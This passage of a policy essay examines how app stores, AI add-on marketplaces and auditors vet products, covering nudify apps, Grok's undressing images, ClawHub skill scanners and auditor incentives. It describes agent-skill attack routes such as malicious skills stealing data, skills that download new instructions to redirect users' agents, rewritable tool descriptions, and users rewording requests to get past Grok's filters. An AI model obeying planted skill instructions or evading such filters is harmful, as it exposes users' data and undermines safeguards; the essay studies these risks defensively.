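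After the April findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Apple declined to comment. Google spokesperson Dan Jackson said that many of the apps were under suspension, enforcement was continuing, and an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the age ratings on Google Play. He added, "When violations of our policies are reported to us, we investigate". Investigating reports is a reasonable way to handle complaints, but it doesn't explain why Google's own reviewers still hadn't found the apps three months after the first list.

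Part of the dispute is over which apps count as nudify apps. Kindroid, a companion chatbot, refused to send a topless picture but sent one of a person in a bikini, and its developer argued that swimwear isn't sexual content. A lawyer for another app, Reface, said Google had investigated it after the January findings and cleared it. A stricter definition would lower the 40% but would still cover the advertised app that offered to undress real people.

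The January findings had some effect. When the researchers retested DreamFace and a face-swapping app from the first investigation, neither app produced nudes anymore, although both produced bikini pictures.

### What the stores stand to gain

Apple and Google take up to 30% of what users pay inside an app. If every nudify app in the January investigation had paid the full rate, the two companies would have received about $35 million between them. They also earn money from the advertisements. The Tech Transparency Project suggests this income may explain their lack of vigilance.

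That explanation is possible but not very convincing, because $35 million over the apps' lifetimes is a trivial sum for either company. The evidence from Epic's lawsuit points to underinvestment instead. The judge found that Apple had been slow to hire more reviewers or adopt automated tools, and that it put little research money into the store. Apple could have afforded much more checking. An expert for Epic calculated that the store's operating margin was above 75% in 2018 and 2019, and Apple's internal figures were broadly consistent with that.

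Apple has defended its commission in court partly by arguing that the money pays for a safer store, according to 9to5Mac's *Report claims App Store hosts widespread nonconsensual AI undressing apps*. But the judge found that Apple had set the 30% rate without analysing what the store cost to run. The fee also isn't tied to how well Apple reviews apps.

The two companies also compete with the developers whose apps they review. Shoemaker testified that Apple had used app review as a weapon against competitors, citing its rejection of Google Voice, a calling app. The judge found little objective evidence for this beyond his testimony, and Shoemaker acknowledged that Apple hadn't known how to respond to an app that was the first of its kind.

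Apple's treatment of game streaming is more troubling. It rejected streaming services from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, then changed its rules to allow them if they listed every game as a separate app, which none of the three did. Music and video services faced no such requirement. Games brought in 76% of the store's revenue in 2017, so the rule protected the store's main source of revenue, whatever Apple's reasons for it. Google has an especially direct conflict of interest over AI apps, because its chatbot, Gemini, competes with ChatGPT and Grok for users of its store.

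### Grok and the price of removing a powerful developer

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available in its own app and on the social network X. In January 2026, X users were asking it to undress women in photos, and in some cases it produced sexualised images of minors. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem. They warned that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, "in public and in court", that their stores are safer than direct downloads (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

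Both apps stayed in both stores. Apple said little in public but was acting in private. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter, obtained by NBC News, that Apple sent to the senators on January 30. Apple had found that both apps broke its rules and had asked their developers for a plan to improve moderation. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple accepted the next version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. It eventually approved a later version of Grok.

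xAI told NBC News that it strictly prohibits the use of its tools to undress real people. NBC found that users could still get around some of the new restrictions by rewording their requests. By the time of the April investigation, however, the Tech Transparency Project's researchers could not get the Grok app to undress anyone, on either type of phone.

There is a good case for how Apple handled this. The threat of removal got results within weeks, and existing users would have kept their copies if Apple had taken the app off the store. Musk's company was also not the only one to get a second chance. After the January investigation, Apple left some of the nudify apps in its store and warned their developers to fix the violations or risk removal.

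But Apple acted after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, according to 9to5Mac, not because its own monitoring had found the problem. It also negotiated in secret, so parents deciding whether to let a teenager use Grok could not know that Apple had found that the app broke the rules.

The remedy also covered only xAI's own apps. The April investigation found that Uncensored AI, an app in Apple's store, used xAI's technology to generate images and produced a topless picture of a clothed woman on request. Its developer, in Tokyo, said he hadn't known Grok could produce such extreme content, and he tightened his settings. App stores review each app separately, even though many apps can use the same model.

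Removing Grok would probably have been expensive for Apple. The previous August, Musk had threatened it with legal action, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in the store, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI's Sam Altman*. Apple also knew from experience that removing an app can lead to years of litigation. It removed Fortnite in August 2020 after Epic added its own payment system to avoid the commission, and the resulting lawsuit is still going on. The courts later found that Apple had wilfully defied an order about its fees, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review that finding, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*. The appeal was still pending in late November, when 32 states and Washington, D.C. backed Epic, as Levytam (2026) reported in *32 States and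 D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*.

Two cases are too few to establish that Apple will remove a powerful developer to protect its commission but not to protect the women in the photos. The cases also differ, since Epic broke its contract deliberately while xAI kept submitting fixes. Still, Apple has shown that it can withstand the loss of a very popular app when it wants to remove one.

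Governments put pressure on stores too. In 2025 Apple removed 2,045 apps in response to government demands, 1,213 of them at Russia's request. The senators complained that Apple and Google had acted much faster when the US Department of Homeland Security pressed them to remove apps for reporting immigration enforcement than they had on Grok. If stores police AI more aggressively, governments are likely to press them to use the same power for other purposes.

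### Privacy labels and outside laboratories

Stores also publish privacy information that developers declare themselves, and they present it in the store's own format. Apple requires each app to display a privacy label that lists the data it collects, and Google Play has a similar "Data safety" section.

Researchers have found that many of these labels are wrong. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), by Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, compared iPhone apps' labels with the apps' behaviour. Among apps labelled as collecting no data, about four in five contained at least one software component used for tracking, and about two-thirds contacted a known tracking company's server when first opened. The second figure is stronger evidence because an app can contain a component without using it. The Mozilla Foundation's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the labels of 40 popular Google Play apps with the apps' own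 privacy policies, a check Google could have done itself, and found discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps.

Google has a better model for security. A developer can have an authorised outside laboratory test its app against a public standard from OWASP, a nonprofit that specialises in software security. If the app passes, its Google Play page can show that it has had an independent security review. The store, the tester and the standard-setter are therefore separate organisations. However, the developer pays the laboratory, which creates a different conflict of interest, and the review is optional for most apps. The review covers matters such as whether the app encrypts data properly, so a nudify app could pass it.

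### What the law has added

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires app stores to let people report illegal content, to handle complaints about their decisions, and to publish figures on both. Apple received 2,120 reports in the first half of 2025, most of them about intellectual property, and acted on 496. Each time, it relied on its own terms and conditions, which it says already prohibit illegal content, so it was applying private rules even where a public law applied.

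In the same six months, Apple received 1,337 complaints about its own decisions under the Act. It had decided 1,003 of them by the end of the period and reversed itself in 179, or 18%. Under an older EU regulation that protects businesses selling through platforms, developers filed 211 complaints about removals and terminated accounts in five years, and Apple reversed its decision in 22, about 10%. Worldwide, developers appealed against 26,305 app removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%.

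These rates are not directly comparable. The complaints under the Act include disputes over customer reviews and advertisements, and Apple says most developers who appeal removals had lost their apps because of fraud or illegality. But the EU figures show that Apple changes a noticeable share of its decisions when it has to review them.

Most of these procedures protect developers from a store that is too strict. If a man uses an approved app to make a fake nude of a classmate, she can report the app, but the store has made no decision about her that she could appeal.

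The United States has gone further with physical goods. In July 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was legally a distributor of the products it stores and ships for other companies that sell on its site. The case involved more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm. In January 2025 the commission ordered Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds. Amazon sued in March to overturn the order, arguing that it only provides logistics for the real sellers. The commission's reasoning rests on Amazon's warehouses and deliveries, so it would not transfer easily to an app store. But app stores could still fall under the broader principle that a company that controls how a product reaches customers should share responsibility when the product is dangerous.

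### How app stores do on the five tests

App stores have the *power to impose consequences*. Apple can stop new downloads of an app without going to court, which no AI auditor can do. The Grok episode shows that a private threat can be enough to change a product.

The app stores' competence at review is uneven. The judge in Epic's case found that human review gives users real protection against apps that pretend to be something else, and Apple removes tens of thousands of fraudulent apps. Apple's and Google's reviewers have done much worse at finding out what an AI app will do when someone tries to misuse it. This problem is fixable, since the Tech Transparency Project needed little more than two phones and some fake photos to test for it.

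Apple has more *access to evidence* than it might seem, because its contract obliges developers to answer questions and hand over any material it reasonably requests. In principle, Apple could ask which model an app uses and what filters the developer has added. But it can't see for itself when a model on a remote server changes, so it would need to repeat its tests after approval.

The stores fail on *independence* because they write the rules, take a share of the revenue, sell the advertisements and compete with some of the companies they judge. *Accountability for the checker's own errors* is also weak. EU law gives developers a way to challenge a wrongful removal, but a store that wrongly approves an app seldom faces any consequence beyond bad publicity.

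A store could keep its power and become more credible if an outside body tested its AI apps and the store enforced the results. That looks more promising than the arrangement the judge found possible, in which Apple would check an app and then let the developer sell it elsewhere. Apple and Google could start by letting such a body test a random sample of the AI apps they have approved, and publishing how many break the rules.

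## How AI marketplaces vet custom chatbots and agent add-ons

AI companies and open-source projects also run their own marketplaces, where outsiders publish extensions for chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that act in other systems on a user's behalf. The extensions come in three main forms. A custom chatbot is a general chatbot with special instructions, and sometimes reference files and connections to outside services. An agent skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability, such as reconciling invoices. A tool server is a program that connects an agent to another system, such as a calendar or database, and gives the agent plain-language descriptions of the available tools.

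### Why an add-on is harder to review than an app

The core of a skill is a text file of instructions for an agent, so a reviewer has to judge prose, and the same sentence can be harmless in one skill and alarming in another. An instruction to send a summary of the user's email to an outside channel is fine in a skill installed for that purpose, but not in one advertised for tidying a calendar. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, studied a large skill marketplace and found that more than half of the skills with an automated warning about data leaving the user's computer still had a clean verdict. They explain that such transfers are legitimate when the publisher discloses them and they fit the skill's purpose.

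The danger of a skill also depends on how much access the user has given the agent that runs it. A skill that runs commands can do little harm on an isolated test machine but a great deal on a laptop that holds a company's passwords. A marketplace reviewer can read the skill's text but doesn't know which kind of computer it will run on.

An add-on can also change after approval. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) describes a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that regularly downloads new instructions from Moltbook's website. Moltbook's operator could use this to change what its 1.5 million users' agents do, without submitting anything to a marketplace. The owner of a tool server can likewise rewrite the tool descriptions that agents read.

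Some marketplaces don't hold the files they list. Skills.sh, a large directory, sends users to code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share software. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills on Skills.sh and a similar directory that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects, which a stranger could have taken over. The researchers reserved the account names and warned the directories.

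### The GPT Store

In early 2024, OpenAI opened a store for custom chatbots, which it calls GPTs. A GPT could send a user's words to outside services through connections called Actions. OpenAI required each Action to link to a privacy policy, but it told users that it might not review the GPTs on its platform.

Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions in May 2024. They found most of them through lists on other websites, because OpenAI offered no way to download its catalogue. They used a language model to classify the data each Action requested and compare it with the Action's privacy policy. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. The model identified the type of data correctly about 92% of the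 time in a sample checked by people, so these percentages are approximate.

One GPT in the study suggested healthy recipes. Its recipe service received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, but an advertising service the developer had added received the user's entire message, including health details. Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1% had at least one Action that collected passwords, access keys or other security credentials, which OpenAI prohibits. Most of these collected access keys for other software, and only 0.7% of the GPTs collected passwords.

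Popular GPTs had problems too. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the 500 most popular GPTs used 109 outside web domains, of which 92 had a working link to a privacy policy. One developer had left in a placeholder address. OpenAI could have caught the dead links with a simple automated check.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Starting in December 2025, developers have had to submit ChatGPT apps for review before OpenAI lists them, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Each app needs a clear privacy policy and may request only the information it needs to work. When a user connects to an app, OpenAI shows what types of data the developer may receive. Posts from October 2026 on OpenAI's community forum mention identity checks and a rejected plugin, which suggests that the company rejects some submissions.

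OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs, with an extension to February for some workplaces, and encourages developers to move to plugins, which combine instructions, files and connected apps. Reviewing apps before listing them is a clear improvement, but it addresses only part of the problem that Wu and colleagues found. OpenAI still says it "does not audit or control" what outside services do with the data they receive from GPTs.

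### How ClawHub labels a skill

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. Its public registry of skills, ClawHub, has attracted more research than most AI marketplaces, partly because criminals began using it early. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills in February 2026 and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. Eight of those were still available when they published their findings. Snyk makes scanners for skills, so it benefits from alarm about them, but it named the eight skills so that others could check. In June, Fadilpašić (2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*) reported new malicious skills on ClawHub, including two that stole data from Macs.

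ClawHub now runs automated checks on every release. In May 2026 it used three scanners, which look for different things:

- VirusTotal runs the files through about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known threats.
- Static analysis searches the code and text for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords.
- SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, examines the instructions and the powers a skill requests.

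ClawScan, an automated reviewer built on a language model, then bases its verdict on the scanners' findings and information about the publisher.

ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's powers match what a user would expect from its description. For example, SkillSpector gave its highest risk score to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, but ClawScan cleared the skill because its description was open about what it did. ClawScan marked a remote control for Roku televisions as suspicious, although a well-known OpenClaw developer had written it, because it could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram and its description did not make this clear.

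Users see a label such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines Pass as "No visible issue above low risk was found" and warns that a Pass is not a guarantee. The public summary also leaves out low-confidence findings.

Users can report a skill, and ClawHub can hide it while staff investigate. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that ClawHub checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can penalise an account automatically if the signs persist after a warning. Publishers who lose access can appeal.

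### Sixty-five thousand skills and few reviewers

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tests whether any of the information on ClawHub can show which skills deserve trust. It compares snapshots of the registry from March, June and July 2026. The number of listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in the 91 days between the first two snapshots.

In June, only 1.72% of listings for these skills had a comment, and 77.86% had neither a comment nor a star. Some users who left no feedback may have read the instructions carefully before installing, but later users can't learn what they found. Stars don't help much either, because they don't show that anyone read the skill.

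Many of the skills could do serious damage if misused. Xiong and Zhang searched the text for signs of 12 kinds of power, such as deleting files or using passwords, and found at least one in 85.06% of the skills they could read. More than half showed signs of running commands on the user's computer. The search only matched words and patterns, so it doesn't show what an agent will do with a skill.

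### The scanners against human judgement

Xiong and Zhang compared the results of VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a large language model (LLM). The three disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills for which all of them had given a clear result. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446.

Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right, so Xiong and Zhang needed human judgements. They narrowed the registry to skills whose files exactly matched copies they had saved in March, which left 276. From these they drew 180, of which 80 had been flagged by at least one scanner and 100 by none. Two people with five and seven years' experience in software security read all 180 without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases on which they differed. They judged that 69 needed review. Xiong and Zhang had divided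 the pool into groups, such as skills flagged by the same combination of scanners, and drawn at least one skill from each, however small, so they weighted each result by the number of skills in the pool that it represented.

Sensitivity ranged from 21.67% for static analysis to 61.06% for the LLM-based scanner, with VirusTotal at 25.11%. VirusTotal also raised many false alarms, since the reviewers judged that about half of the skills it flagged needed no review.

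Of 100 skills that human reviewers would send for review, static analysis would catch about 22 and the LLM-based scanner would catch 61, and each would pass the rest.

Using all three scanners together helps only slightly more than using the LLM-based scanner alone. The reviewers still wanted to look more closely at 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills needed review and that all three scanners missed about 37 of those. A user who avoided every skill flagged by any scanner would therefore avoid about 65% of the skills that needed review, only four percentage points more than with the LLM-based scanner alone.

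The same rates show that a pass from static analysis provided almost no reassurance. About 39% of the pool needed review, and the share was still about 34% among skills that static analysis had passed. It was about 23% among those that the LLM-based scanner had passed.

A "passed" badge should therefore mean that a particular tool checked a particular version and didn't find the problems it looks for. It doesn't mean the skill is safe or that a person has read it. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show the version checked, the date, and whether a person or a program did the checking. If a scanner couldn't read a skill, they want registries to mark it as unresolved instead of clean.

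The sensitivity rates describe the pool of 276 skills, not the whole registry, and the pool contains only older skills that had not changed since March. With so few cases, the LLM-based scanner's true sensitivity in the pool could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70%. Reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human attention, such as one about privacy or money, even if the skill was not malicious. A scanner that misses 78 of 100 such skills could therefore still be good at catching malware. ClawHub has also changed its checks since June, so the old rates may not apply to today's labels. OpenClaw now lists SkillSpector, the A.I.G scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and its own ClawScan analysis.

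### Why estimates of bad skills differ so widely

Estimates of how many skills are bad vary widely. The figures below all come from the first half of 2026.

| What the figure counts | Marketplace | Share of skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from SkillSpector | ClawHub | 48.7% | Koc and colleagues |
| Skills the marketplace's own checks reported as suspicious | ClawHub | 46.8% | Holzbauer and colleagues |
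| At least one critical issue found by Snyk's scanner | ClawHub | 13.4% | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| Flags from a single scanner, Socket | Skills.sh | 3.8% | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| Malicious skills confirmed by hand | ClawHub | at least 1.9% | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| "Malicious" verdicts from ClawScan | ClawHub | 0.3% | Koc and colleagues |

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. SkillSpector flags skills that have a lot of power, including legitimate ones, while a "malicious" verdict claims that a skill is meant to do harm. ClawScan labeled 37.8% of skills "suspicious" in May 2026, which Koc and colleagues explain means that a user should review the skill before trusting it.

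The share of skills flagged as suspicious also depends on the scanner. The marketplaces' own checks flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub and 23% on Skills.sh. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same Cisco scanner on both, it flagged 16.7% and 14.0%, so most of the apparent gap may come from differences between the marketplaces' scanners.

Scanners also rarely agree on individual skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh and found only 33 that all five flagged. Koc and colleagues, using data from ClawHub, found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one of the marketplace's three scanners. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawScan judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. The pattern reversed for suspicious skills, with SkillSpector flagging 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. This makes sense because antivirus engines look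 for harmful files and SkillSpector looks for excessive powers. But several of the study's researchers work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA. The study also measures agreement among automated tools, not their accuracy, because the verdicts it used came from a language model.

Agreement between scanners may be higher for some kinds of skill. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 19.6% of ClawHub's software-engineering skills, compared with about 5% across the whole registry in Koc and colleagues' data.

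Some differences between scanners' reports are only in how they label a risk. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, compared four scanners' reports on 386 skills that appear on both Skills.sh and ClawHub. When they grouped the findings by how each risk works, 79.9% of the risks appeared in only one scanner's report. Among the risks that more than one scanner reported, two scanners flagged the same installation command, but one labeled it a supply chain attack and the other labeled it data exfiltration. In another case, the scanners reached different verdicts on a skill for sending voice messages that handled an access key carelessly. Snyk's scanner recommended blocking the skill, while the other three passed it.

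Many skills flagged by scanners can look harmless in context. Holzbauer and colleagues sampled 2,887 cases in which two scanners had raised serious concerns, and used a language model to review each skill together with its surrounding GitHub project. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This figure covers only skills that scanners had already flagged and excludes ClawHub, so it is not the share of all skills that are dangerous. It could also be too low, because the model read only part of each project and an attacker can make a project look legitimate.

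High scores on test sets need similar caution. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) caught 95.05% of the problem skills in a curated collection, far above the 61% that Xiong and Zhang measured for the best scanner on ClawHub. The results don't conflict, because they come from different scanners and skills. But most of the problem skills the newer scanner missed lacked obvious signs of malice, and the same is probably true of many skills that worry human reviewers.

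Some marketplace skills are malicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) collected 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and manually reviewed 359 that its tool had flagged. Of those, 82 hid a harmful purpose behind a useful one. This count doesn't show how common malicious skills are across the marketplaces, but it is enough to justify checking for them.

### Minimum duties for marketplaces

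If scanners miss this much, marketplaces also need to limit the damage from bad skills that get through. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, imagines a finance team that installs an extension to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier calls because the agent has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can establish which extension ran, what it could access, or whether switching it off would stop it.

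Bouzoukas, a technologist who works on platform governance, proposes six duties. A marketplace should:

1. verify who published each extension and track its versions;
2. state in plain language what the extension can access, and grant only what it needs;
3. restrict risky actions by default;
4. give users a readable record of what ran and what it changed;
5. be able to disable an extension quickly, so that it actually stops running;
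6. remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify affected users.

He also wants marketplaces to publish the share of extensions that have both verified publishers and clear access disclosures, and how long it usually takes to disable and remove a malicious extension. Independent reviewers could check these figures against a sample of the marketplace's records.

ClawHub meets some of these duties in part. Nearly every listing names an owner, but a name is easy to imitate. In June 2026, Manifold Security found 23 skills whose names looked like those of official OpenClaw or ClawHub products, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a Chinese news brief. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, warns that this endangers anyone who relies on such names. There was no evidence of malicious code in the skills. ClawHub tightened its naming rules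 on the day of the announcement and removed the listings within two days. It did well to act so fast, but verifying publishers first would have prevented the problem. As of May, ClawHub had not yet introduced digital signatures for skills.

Its record on declared permissions is worse. Xiong and Zhang searched for signs of powerful abilities and found 153,986 matches, of which only 450 came from a formal declaration by the publisher. The search may have missed declarations in unusual formats, but this evidence suggests that users mostly have to read a skill to work out what it can do.

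ClawHub can hide or remove a listing, but its moderation rules don't commit it to a deadline or to notifying people who have already installed the skill. Notice matters because removing a listing doesn't delete the copies on users' computers.

Bouzoukas suggests that consumer protection agencies could require disclosure, activity records and notice, and that governments could demand the same from any marketplace whose extensions they use in public services. Governments could set these purchasing conditions without a new law.

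### The objections from openness and cost

Openness is much of the appeal of these marketplaces. A hobbyist can write a useful skill in an afternoon and publish it without a company, a budget or a lawyer. Identity checks would discourage some of these people, especially those with good reasons to stay anonymous, and strict rules can favour large firms with compliance departments. Bouzoukas acknowledges that minimum standards can protect established companies from competition if they become a proprietary badge, but he thinks small marketplaces could afford the basic duties.

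Strict marketplaces may also lose publishers to places with no checks. Of the 238,180 different skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected, 38% were on GitHub but not in any of the three marketplaces they studied. Users can install these skills directly from GitHub.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend holding every skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. If 13.4% of new skills had such a finding, ClawHub would have had about 3,500 to review from March 2026 alone. At half an hour each, that would take 11 people working full time for a month. An open-source project may struggle to pay that many reviewers, though Apple can pay hundreds to review apps.

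Automated checks are much cheaper. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one cent per skill to have a language model read the surrounding project. At that price, checking all 1.3 million-plus skills listed on Skills.sh in October 2026 would cost around $13,000. A marketplace of that size can't reasonably cite cost as a reason to skip such checks.

Even a rich company may limit which customers get security checks. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened a marketplace of Claude add-ons to small teams in February 2026 and began scanning add-ons for malicious code in August, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan. That plan requires at least 20 seats. Charging extra for a malware check is hard to defend, because small companies are the least likely to have someone who can read the code.

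The objections are strongest against requiring every publisher to pass a human review before listing, and much weaker against declared permissions, fast removal and notice to users, which leave publishing open to anyone. A marketplace could also start its human reviews with the most downloaded skills. On ClawHub, the top tenth, about 6,500 listings, received 46.93% of all downloads. Publishers can inflate download counts, so marketplaces should use popularity to choose which skills to review first, not to judge which ones users can trust.

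Outsiders also need lasting access to a marketplace's files to test its checks. While Xiong and Zhang were working, the public archive of ClawHub's skills went offline and the registry stopped showing the text of comments. They had to rely on a copy of the archive they had saved in March, which is partly why they could test the scanners on only 276 of more than 65,000 skills.

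## Who chooses and pays the auditor

App stores and AI marketplaces check other people's products at their own expense, but a company usually chooses and pays its own outside auditor. This arrangement, called "auditee pays", is normal for company accounts, factory inspections and credit ratings. An Illinois law will apply it to AI from January 2028, requiring large developers to commission their own audits and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) from the AI ethics lab MINT.

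### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an auditor cares only about money. It will shade a report, or make it kinder than the evidence justifies, when

G > p × L

Here G is what the auditor gains by shading its findings, including any part of the fee that depends on a good result and the profit on future work for the client. The chance that someone exposes the shading is p, and L is what the auditor would then lose in fines, clients and licences.

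In a hypothetical case, an audit firm discovers that an AI developer skipped some of the safety tests it had promised to run. If the firm leaves this out of its report, it keeps the client, which is worth $1 million in future profit. The chance of exposure is 5%, and exposure would cost the firm $10 million. The expected loss is therefore $500,000, so the firm gains $500,000 on average by keeping quiet.

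Several reforms could change this, and they act on different terms. One is the backcheck, in which someone else repeats the auditor's measurement unannounced. The figures below are invented.

| Reform | What changes | Gain from shading | Expected loss | Does shading still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $1 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| A public body picks the auditor and pays a fixed fee | G falls to whatever favours the client can still offer | $100,000 | $500,000 | No |
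| Backchecks | p rises to 20% | $1 million | $2 million | No |
| Heavier penalties | L rises to $15 million | $1 million | $750,000 | Yes |
| A $500,000 bonus for accuracy | L rises to $10.5 million | $1 million | $525,000 | Yes |
| The bonus and backchecks together | p and L both rise | $1 million | $2.1 million | No |

The bonus does little by itself because the auditor loses it only if someone catches the mistake. A higher fee paid by the client gives the auditor more reason to keep the client happy, while a higher fee paid from a public pool gives the auditor more to lose from being struck off.

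Penalties are also limited because an audit firm can't lose more than it owns. A firm worth $10 million risks $10 million whether the failure it overlooked causes $20 million or $20 billion in damage. For the worst AI risks, raising p or cutting G looks more promising than raising L.

### Shopping for a rating

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower usually pays. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) modelled this market in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, a borrower sees the rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others allow for the agencies' incentives. An agency that inflates a rating earns a fee now but risks losing future business if the borrower defaults.

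In the model, competition between agencies can make the market work worse, because a borrower can approach several and publish only the most flattering rating. This kind of shopping does harm even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an honest AI auditor wrongly clears an unsafe system 20% of the time (another invented figure). If auditors' errors are independent, a developer with an unsafe system has a 36% chance of a clean result when it consults two such auditors and publishes the better report.

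Reputation also disciplines rating agencies least in a boom, when defaults are rare and so few inflated ratings come to light. Trusting investors are also plentiful then, which makes a good rating worth more to the borrower. AI may be in a similar position today, with many eager investors and few harms that anyone could trace to a careless audit.

Evidence from credit ratings before the 2008 crisis supports the same conclusion. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies. The first compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. The second found that, within one agency, the team that monitored complex securities judged them more accurately than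 the team that dealt with clients. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so some people inside the agency apparently knew that some ratings were too high.

In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings up front. This gives an agency less reason to please the borrower, but the borrower can still hide a bad rating unless it must be published. An AI law could address this by requiring developers to name every auditor they consulted, including any they dropped.

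Consulting work gives a client another way to put pressure on its auditor. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron could have ended the non-audit work, and with it more than half of Andersen's income from the account, without dismissing Andersen as auditor. Investors would have noticed a dismissal. Many auditors sold consulting to their clients without a scandal, so the payments don't prove that consulting corrupted Enron's audit. But Andersen collapsed in 2002, and the risk of losing the whole firm had not been enough to make it careful. One likely reason is that the partner who runs a big account gets most of the credit for keeping it, while the whole firm bears the loss if an audit fails.

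Congress responded by restricting the services auditors may sell to their clients and creating a board to inspect the auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not do so. American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest test of changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator.

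The system's rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI, but they didn't work. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

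Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something else in 2009 and 2010. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
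- Staff from independent engineering colleges backchecked 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent backcheckers to a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

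In the ordinary audits, 29% of readings falsely showed that the plant was within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the backcheckers found that 59% were. The auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. It is encouraging that the Gujarat auditors became much more accurate when the terms changed, because some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial, however hard they try.

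Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the ordinary group's. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the plants' records suggest those readings were genuine.

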